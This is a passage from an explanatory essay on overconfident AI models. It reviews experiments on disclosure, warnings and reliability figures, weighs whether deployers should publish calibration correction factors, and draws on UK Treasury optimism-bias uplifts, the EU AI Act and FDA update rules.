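| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of error in the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. The gap between suggestions and estimates grew by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance, so people who were warned ended up with higher estimates than people who weren't. To explain the worse advice, Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to mislead someone who had been warned.

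Whether people discounted the advice too little depends on what their estimates are compared with. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly that. Errors were larger after disclosure because the estimates were more scattered. But people generally guessed low in this task. Even advisers who gained from accuracy privately estimated $15.62, and compared with that, the estimates after disclosure were about $2.50 too high. Cain acknowledges this problem and reports a second experiment using house prices, which the 261 participants could judge better. Advisers who gained from high estimates again exaggerated more after disclosure, suggesting $255,000 on average instead of $236,000. This time, people discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed.

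A finished AI model doesn't change its confidence because a warning has appeared on the screen, so its users have a steadier bias to correct for than the students with the coin jars did. But they could well find discounting just as hard, because a number affects people even when they know it is wrong.

In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Each student also read a warning that the suggestion was random, that its source might have had some motive, or that its source wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers followed the suggestion, and which warning they read made no reliable difference. Because everyone got a warning, the experiment can't show that warnings are useless, but it suggests that a reader who knows that a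 stated confidence of 90% is too high may still start from 90% and adjust too little.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, the favourable results are a poor guide to AI, since an overconfident model is often right and isn't deliberately lying to its users.

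### Showing people how an AI fails

A deployer could also demonstrate a weakness instead of describing it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who assessed 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each prediction came with a score for how likely the spot was to be a melanoma, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas of the image that most influenced the AI.

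Five groups saw different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both kinds. The fifth saw both kinds, then saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same spot could change the prediction a lot.

The clearest difference was between this last group and the group with no examples. It appeared in people's ratings of individual predictions, but not in a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand. The introduction people read explained about 3% of the variation in how far their ratings were from the AI's actual performance, while the set of 15 cases they saw explained over 30%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than what people read in advance.

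That comparison probably understates the effect of the introductions relative to the set of cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. A person who rated every prediction at 70% would be close to the truth with one set and far from it with another, even without noticing any difference in the AI's accuracy. In the raw ratings, before the researchers compared them with the AI's performance, the set of cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

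Participants only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether the demonstration would have changed how they used a prediction. The study also examined fragile predictions rather than overconfidence.

### Telling operators how reliable an alarm is

Operators of alarm systems have received more exact information. Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students searched images for threats with an automated aid while doing a tracking task. With the less reliable of two aids, 15 of 50 images contained a threat. The aid caught 13 and missed 2, and it also raised 11 false alarms. Each group of students learned about the aid's reliability in a different form:

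| Figure given in advance | Value | Silences accepted without checking, second half | Total score, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 49% | 265 |
| Share of threats caught; share of safe images passed | 87%; 69% | 36% | 256 |
| Share of alarms that are true; share of silences that are right | 54%; 92% | 85% | 278 |

All of these figures describe the same aid, but only the last pair shows how likely an alarm or a silence is to be correct. To work that out from the second pair, an operator would need to know how common threats are and apply Bayes' rule. Even experts find this hard. Schuler cites a study in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

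People can make the same mistake with confidence labels. In the invoice records, 75% of the figures marked "90%" are right, and 57% of the right figures are marked "90%". A reviewer needs the first percentage, and a table that gave her the second instead would mislead her.

Schuler then ran an experiment of 100 trials with 78 students, whose aid was right on 67% of its alarms and 75% of its silences. One group was told these percentages in advance, another was given them as counts, and a third was given no figures. In the first quarter of the session, the group given counts accepted 48% of silences without checking, compared with 28% in the group given no figures. In the last quarter, the rates were 54% and 42%. Average rates didn't differ reliably between the groups, but by the end 10 of the 26 people given counts were accepting nearly every silence without checking, compared with 4 of the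 26 given no figures.

Giving people figures in advance didn't lead to better results. Final scores averaged 276 with no figures, 280 with percentages and 284 with counts, a difference within the range of chance. Everyone learned the outcome after each trial, so people who started with no figures could discover the bias for themselves. Advance figures might help more where people rarely learn the outcome, as is the case for most users of AI, but this experiment couldn't test that.

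A wrong figure for an aid's reliability may do little harm to people with enough experience using it. Schuler describes a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people read a sometimes false statement about how reliable an aid was, then used the aid for two or four days. The aid was right 75% of the time. The statements didn't affect how much people followed it.

### Four things a user could be told

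A deployer who knows about a bias could say only that the AI is overconfident, or could give users a number to subtract. It could publish a table of how often answers with each label are right, or it could correct the score before anyone sees it. For the invoice tool, these would work out as follows:

| What the reviewer gets | What she has to do | Average error if she does it exactly |
|---|---|---|
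| "This tool is overconfident" | Guess how much to subtract | 4.5 points at best |
| "Subtract 15 points" | Subtract | 4.5 points |
| "90% means 75%, 70% means 60%, 50% means 50%" | Look up each label | 0 points |
| A score of 75%, 60% or 50% | Nothing | 0 points |

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all four on the same biased AI. Li and colleagues came closest to testing the plain warning, but they presented their statement with an example and feedback.

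Nobody seems to have tested telling users to subtract a fixed number from the AI's stated confidence. Users wouldn't have to guess the size of the bias, but they would also lower the invoice tool's 50% labels, which were accurate, to 35%.

The alarm figures are the closest test of the table. Stanciu and Fiser's participants also had the figures they needed and failed to correct, but they had to work out the correction themselves. A table with one entry per label would supply it.

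Correcting the AI's confidence score has the most direct evidence in its favour, from Li and colleagues' first experiment. The overconfident and calibrated AIs were equally accurate, but the calibrated one stated 10 points less confidence on average, as if an engineer had corrected it. People gained 11.9 points of accuracy from the calibrated AI and 7.2 from the overconfident one. That 4.7-point difference is much larger than the 0.8 points that came with the warning and feedback.

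*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. Participants saw the model's raw confidence, a calibrated figure that was usually visibly lower, or no confidence figure. Those who saw the calibrated figure were just as likely as the others to switch to the AI's wrong answers. All the participants were new to the task, and earlier research had found that people rely on an AI more when they are unsure of themselves. When the calibrated figure was shown as a frequency, participants adjusted their confidence in their own answers more appropriately, but they still followed the AI when it was wrong.

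The effect of telling users about the bias may also depend on what else they see on the screen. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence percentages had little effect on reliance when people could also see the model's overall accuracy. Correcting the percentages might also make little difference in that situation.

A corrected score can also mislead people who have already learned to discount the old one. If the supplier doesn't tell the invoice reviewer about the change, she will keep halving the log-odds of every label and read the new 75% as 63%.

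## Should deployers publish correction factors?

A deployer is the organisation that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it built the model. It often knows better than its users how far to trust the system's confidence. For example, the supplier of the invoice tool might find from its customers' records that figures marked "90%" are right 75% of the time, and it could print this in the manual. This would be a correction factor, which is a published number, formula or table that converts stated confidence into expected accuracy.

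The argument for publishing one has four premises:

1. The bias is systematic, so a correction based on past answers will fit future ones.
2. The deployer can measure the bias better than its users can.
3. Users can apply the correction.
4. The deployer will keep the correction current.

If all four premises are true, people who now take the labels at face value will judge the tool's answers better. But the deployer could instead use the same measurements to correct the score on the screen, so the argument for publishing also needs the premise that publishing adds something a corrected score would not.

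### One number for many kinds of work

Some AI systems are underconfident on some tasks and overconfident on others. Claude Sonnet 4, as described earlier, was underconfident by 16 points on reading passages and overconfident by 26 on logic puzzles. A single published correction factor would make its confidence less accurate on at least one of these tasks.

A supplier could publish a separate factor for each kind of task and each version of the model, but this would take a lot of checking. To estimate how often a confidence label is right to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the supplier needs about 290 checked answers if the label is right 75% of the time, 370 if it is right 60% of the time and 380 if it is right half the time. Three such labels on four kinds of invoice would take about 4,200 checked answers, and the next version would take as many again.

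A reviewer who spot-checks one figure in twenty would have to process more than 80,000 figures to collect that many. A deployer with 200 customers would need only 21 checked answers from each. So the objection is a good one against publishing a single number, but the reply also supports the second premise, because only the deployer can collect enough checked answers for a more detailed correction.

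A correction table still covers only the differences that someone thought to measure. If the tool does badly on faded receipts and the supplier's table has no row for them, the reviewer will apply the wrong row and feel more sure of her judgment than she did before she had the table.

### Who does the measuring

The deployer has the most data, but it also has a reason to make its tool look good. Even an honest measurement can mislead customers. The tool in the earlier example marks everything "90%" and is right on 95% of routine items and 60% of hard ones. If nine in ten of the deployer's test items are routine, it will measure an accuracy of 91.5% and report that the label slightly understates the tool's accuracy. A customer whose work is half hard items will get 77.5%, which is 14 points below the published figure.

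Outsiders can measure calibration too, as Scale Labs and *ConfidenceBench* have done, and a company can't as easily choose their tests to its own advantage. But these tests put exam questions to models, while the reviewer works on invoices, using a product with its own instructions and its own way of asking for confidence. Outside tests can therefore show that a supplier's claims are implausible, but they can't give her the table she needs.

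A better safeguard is for the supplier to publish how it chose the test items, how many there were of each kind, and the results for each kind separately. The customer could then work out her own average from the 95% and the 60%, whatever mix the supplier had used. She could also check a random sample of her own, perhaps fifty answers. That would be too few to build a table, but if the table gave 91.5% and her sample showed about 77.5%, she would have good reason to doubt the table.

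### Users who already discount

People don't reliably use what they are told about an AI's bias, though they do better with figures that need no further calculation. A correction factor can also harm the people who need it least.

Suppose a reviewer has learned from experience to subtract 15 points from the "90%" label, which gives the correct 75%. The supplier then publishes advice to subtract 15 points. If she thinks this is in addition to the correction she already makes, she will subtract 30 points in total and get 60%, which is 15 points too low.

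The same thing happens if the supplier corrects the score without announcing it and she goes on subtracting. Suppose a share s of users already discount perfectly and the rest take the score at face value. The correction changes the average error from 15 × (1 − s) points to 15 × s, so it helps on average if fewer than half of users discount. If a quarter do, the average error falls from 11.25 points to 3.75, but the most experienced users bear all of the remaining error.

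(A quarter is roughly the share who noticed the bias in the city-photograph experiment without being told. Those people had little experience with the AI, and noticing a bias isn't the same as correcting for it, so the share in an office could be quite different.)

The deployer can reduce this harm with a dated notice: "Since 1 March the confidence scores have been corrected. If you used to read 90% as something lower, please stop." If a share n of the people who discount follow the notice, the average error is 15 × s × (1 − n). Nobody seems to have measured n. The ship experiments suggest that old expectations persist after reliability changes, but those participants were not told about the change.

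The wording of the factor also matters. With "Subtract 15 points", readers adjust from their own starting estimates, which differ. "Figures marked 90% are right 75% of the time" states the accuracy directly, so a reviewer who already expects 75% will see that she has nothing to change. She could still go lower if she distrusts the supplier, but she would be doing so deliberately, not discounting twice by mistake.

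### Keeping the factor current

A correction factor that was right last year can be worse than none. If an update removes the tool's overconfidence but the manual still lists a 15-point correction, anyone who applies it will estimate the tool's accuracy 15 points too low. As shown earlier, subtracting a number helps only while the tool's true overconfidence is more than half that number, so this correction becomes harmful once overconfidence drops below 7.5 points.

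A deployer can tie the correction factor to a named version and withdraw it when the version changes. This works if the deployer knows about the change, but many deployers rent the model from another company, and some changes and faults happen without their knowledge. They can pin a version where the developer allows it, and run the same test invoices every week to catch other changes and faults.

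Deployers have little incentive to re-measure a flattering correction factor, because measuring costs money and they gain little by finding out that the factor has expired. Printing an expiry date on the table would help, because readers could see that the factor was out of date even if the deployer did nothing.

### Why not just correct the score?

This is the most serious objection to publishing correction factors, and it mostly holds for numerical scores. A reviewer who sees a corrected score doesn't have to look up or remember anything, and the limited evidence described earlier favours correcting the score over giving a warning.

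Defenders of publishing can answer that much of an AI's confidence comes in prose, such as "this is certainly the right form", where there is no score to correct. But a deployer can sometimes correct prose too, by matching the phrases to the model's internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did in their simulation. A deployer that can't control the wording could publish how often answers containing "certainly" are right. This would be a rough guide at best, because readers also respond to length and tone, and "certainly" may apply to only one of ten claims in a long answer.

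More generally, publishing lets customers check a correction, so it is useful in addition to correcting the scores, not only as a substitute. If a supplier changes the scores and publishes nothing, its customers have to trust that answers scored at 75% are now right 75% of the time. If it also publishes a table showing the results for each corrected label, they can compare the table with their own records.

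### Four policies compared

The table compares the policies for the invoice tool. It gives the average gap, in points, between how often a user expects the tool to be right and how often it is. The new user takes whatever she sees at face value. The experienced user has already learned to halve the log-odds, which is right for this tool, and keeps doing so unless the policy gives her a final figure. In the last column, an update has made the original labels accurate, but the deployer has forgotten to revise its correction.

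| Policy | New user | Experienced user | New user after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the displayed score, without notice | 0 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Publish a calibration table | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Publish one factor ("subtract 15 points") | 4.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Announce changes only | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |

The single factor does worst with experienced users and after the update, and it isn't the best in any column. A table with three rows is hardly longer than the single factor, which is tempting because it fits in one sentence.

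The calibration table looks best here partly because the comparison assumes that people consult it. Someone with 300 invoices to get through may read it once and then go back to relying on the labels, which would bring her error back to 10.5 points. A corrected score doesn't depend on her diligence. However, experienced users may keep discounting it out of habit, a problem that a dated notice addresses.

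Announcing changes doesn't help a new user who never learned about the bias. But it costs little, and it is the only one of the four policies that doesn't require measuring calibration, so a deployer that can't afford to check thousands of answers can still tell people when the model changed. Based on these figures, the best policy for a numerical score is to correct it, announce the date, and publish the table so that others can check the correction. For prose it can't control, a deployer has to choose between publishing a rough table and announcing changes.

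### A rival proposal: exaggerate

All of this assumes that the aim is for people to know how often the AI is right. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) aimed instead for the best final decisions, and found that an AI with exaggerated confidence can produce them.

Their participants answered 32 two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm in online comments or people's incomes. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. They got no feedback on individual questions. The "AI" advice was in fact the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

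In the first round, people changed their answer only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. The distortion had the form

displayed log-odds = β + α × real log-odds

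where the log-odds are those of the answer the AI favours. This is the straight-line discount rule again, but the AI's side applies it, and in the opposite direction. With α = 1 and β = 1, advice with a real confidence of 50% would appear as 73%, 70% as 86%, and 90% as 96%. The fitted β was large, so the AI never appeared to be only slightly sure.

New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence, assigned at random. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports in *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) that exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 points on the cities task.

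Exaggeration worked because the advice was much more accurate than people's own judgments. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people in the first round had been right 64% of the time on their own. Almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped, which Vodrahalli and colleagues list as a limitation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which also used city photographs, the AI was right 70% of the time and people about 65%, and overconfidence made the AI's help less beneficial. The two results are compatible because exaggeration helps people who wrongly ignore a better adviser but harms those who have reason to be selective.

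The invoice reviewer can't check every figure. If she should check those that are less than 80% likely to be right, an AI that reports 86% when the true chance is 70% will lead her to skip figures she should check.

The study also didn't examine what happens over time. Its model treats each person as static, though the study notes that people may adapt to an AI and that changing the AI may affect how they adapt. A user who sees outcomes could learn that "86%" means 70% and start to discount it. With b = −1 and w = 1, she would exactly cancel the distortion in the example. The deployer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect, and its users would have learned that its labels are inflated. Without seeing outcomes, people would probably not learn this, so the benefit might last, but only while the AI stayed better than its users.

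Exaggerating an AI's confidence is incompatible with publishing correction factors, because a table showing that "86% means 70%" reveals the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. A more honest way to pursue the same aim is to tell people how often they and the AI are each right, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would work as well in the study's tasks.

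### A precedent: the Treasury's uplifts

For more than twenty years, the British government has published correction factors for human forecasts. Officials who plan a railway or a hospital tend to underestimate the cost. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, therefore requires them to raise their estimates of cost and time, and lower those of benefits, at the outset.

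Planners should base the size of the adjustment on their own organisation's past forecast errors. If they have no such records, they can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which rest on a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald:

| Type of project | Starting uplift to capital cost | Target by contract award |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, and the development of software and systems | 200% | 10% |
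| Unusual or complex civil engineering, such as innovative rail projects | 66% | 6% |
| Unusual or complex buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 3% |
| Ordinary buildings, such as offices | 24% | 2% |

Planners start at the higher figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past overruns. Someone independent should verify the evidence before they do. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a £100 million project with a 66% uplift, or £66 million. The planners find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project's cost before uplift rises to £110 million, and the uplift falls to £36 million. An AI supplier could similarly shrink its correction when it fixes a known fault and tests the repair.

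#### Revision

The Treasury's generic figures are out of date. In its slides *The 2020 Green Book review and Refresh*, HM Treasury promised new values for early 2021. Yet the worked example of June 2026 still uses 66%, a figure from guidance dated April 2013, which took it from the 2002 study.

The Department for Transport has done better. It commissioned *Optimism Bias Study*, in which De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues examined 2,050 rail projects. They recommended an uplift of 64% at the earliest stages, close to the 66% then in use for the very first stage. For projects with a single chosen design, they recommended halving the uplift from 18% to 9%. Nobody could have known which of the old factors was still about right without measuring again.

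The department then paid Oxford Global Projects for a wider revision, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which found an average overrun of 50% for IT projects at the outline stage. The Treasury's table puts software development in the category with a 200% uplift. This fourfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though the two figures come from different samples and the newer average leaves out the most extreme projects.

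#### Variation and double counting

In the same IT figures, the average hides a wide spread. The median overrun was zero, so at least half of the projects cost no more than planned, while one in five ran over by more than 60%. An uplift of 50% would be wrong for nearly all of them. The Department for Transport now publishes the full distributions in its *TAG* optimism bias workbook so that planners can see the range. In 2017, actuaries complained that large uplifts may distort comparisons between projects, as TransportXtra reported in *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*.

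Planners can also correct an estimate for risk twice. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, was already adding about 60% for risk to its first-stage cost estimates. De Reyck and colleagues found that these raised estimates needed only another 3%. An official who didn't know this and added the standard 64% would turn a £100 million estimate into £262 million, when £165 million would have been about right. The researchers published separate uplifts for the raw and raised estimates. Oxford Global Projects also warns readers to use its figures only on costs that include no allowance for risk. For an AI tool, the equivalent is to state on the table whether it applies to the original labels or the corrected ones.

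#### Effect

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 38% in the 50 projects of the 2002 study. The average was 5% in 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made such adjustments compulsory in 2003.

This result is weaker than it looks. The earlier projects were public works of many kinds, while the later ones were all transport. Park measured overruns only from the point of full design, whereas the Treasury's starting uplifts reflect overruns from the earlier outline stage. The later budgets also include the allowance for overruns. If a planner expects a project to cost £100 million, the budget is raised to £138 million and the project costs £138 million, there is no overrun even though the planner was as optimistic as ever. Corrections are meant to prevent overruns in this way, but the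 lack of an overrun doesn't show that anyone's forecasts improved.

Park's comparison with the United States gives a more believable estimate of the method's effect than the 33-point gap between the earlier and later British projects, though the countries differ in other ways. In the United States, 68 projects without the method overran by 7.7% on average, close to the British 5%. But American budgets are meant to be more cautious. They should be enough for 70% of projects and were enough for 53%, while British budgets should be enough for half and were enough for 62%. When Park raised the British budgets to the American standard, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget on average, about 12 points better than the American ones.

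Individual forecasts are still wrong even if the average is now right. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. An official can't use a correction to the average to identify which project will go wrong, just as the reviewer can't use one to identify which of her "90%" figures are bad.

The Treasury's record also includes a measurement that flattered a policy the government favoured. In the 2002 study, projects under the private finance initiative, in which companies fund and build public works, overran by only 1%, compared with 47% for traditional ones. *An Examination of the UK Treasury's Evidence Base* (Pollock, Price and Player, 2007) reviewed the five studies behind the claim that the initiative reduced overruns. Only one attempted the comparison, and it covered just 11 of 451 privately financed projects. Among the projects that Park collected later, privately financed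 ones overran by 9% and the rest by 4%. Park had only eight privately financed projects, so her figure is no firmer than the Treasury's, but outsiders with access to the data did what the second premise requires.

Park notes that forecasters may become more optimistic if they expect someone to adjust their figures. A finished AI model doesn't react to a correction table in a manual, but the company that trains the next model might put less effort into reducing overconfidence if the published correction makes the problem seem already dealt with.

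### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a published correction, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metric used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe changes the provider planned in advance and give users what they need to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes letting them understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and repeats that the instructions must state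 it.

None of these articles mentions calibration. A provider could declare that its tool is right 84.5% of the time without saying how often answers labeled "90%" are right. One could argue that Article 13 already requires that information where a system displays confidence labels, because users can't interpret the labels without it. An invoice tool would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

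The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed these as fixed dates. On that timetable, a company that publishes calibration figures now does so voluntarily.

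American rules on medical devices deal more directly with updates. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their risks.

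The law allows the FDA to require labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The guidance, which isn't binding, also recommends telling users about the changes. A radiologist could therefore learn that her software had a new version and how accurate it was in testing. But she would learn what its confidence scores now mean only if the manufacturer chose to measure that or the FDA asked for it.

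### What laboratories publish

AI developers have occasionally published calibration results, mostly as research findings. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves for a set of multiple-choice questions. Before the final stages of training, the model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with a calibration error of 0.7 points. Afterwards, the error was 7.4 points. In 2024 the company released SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with curves showing that its models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy.

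Results like these show that a bias exists, but they are of little use as correction factors because they describe one model on one test. The GPT-4 curves also plot internal probabilities that a ChatGPT user never sees. No large developer seems to maintain a table, updated with each version, of what its models' stated confidence means for different kinds of work. Abraham and Bucknall found that notices of changed behaviour are patchy too.

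A deployer that wants to publish a table will therefore have to measure calibration on its own product. It is better placed to do this than the developer, who doesn't know whether the model is reading invoices or X-rays.
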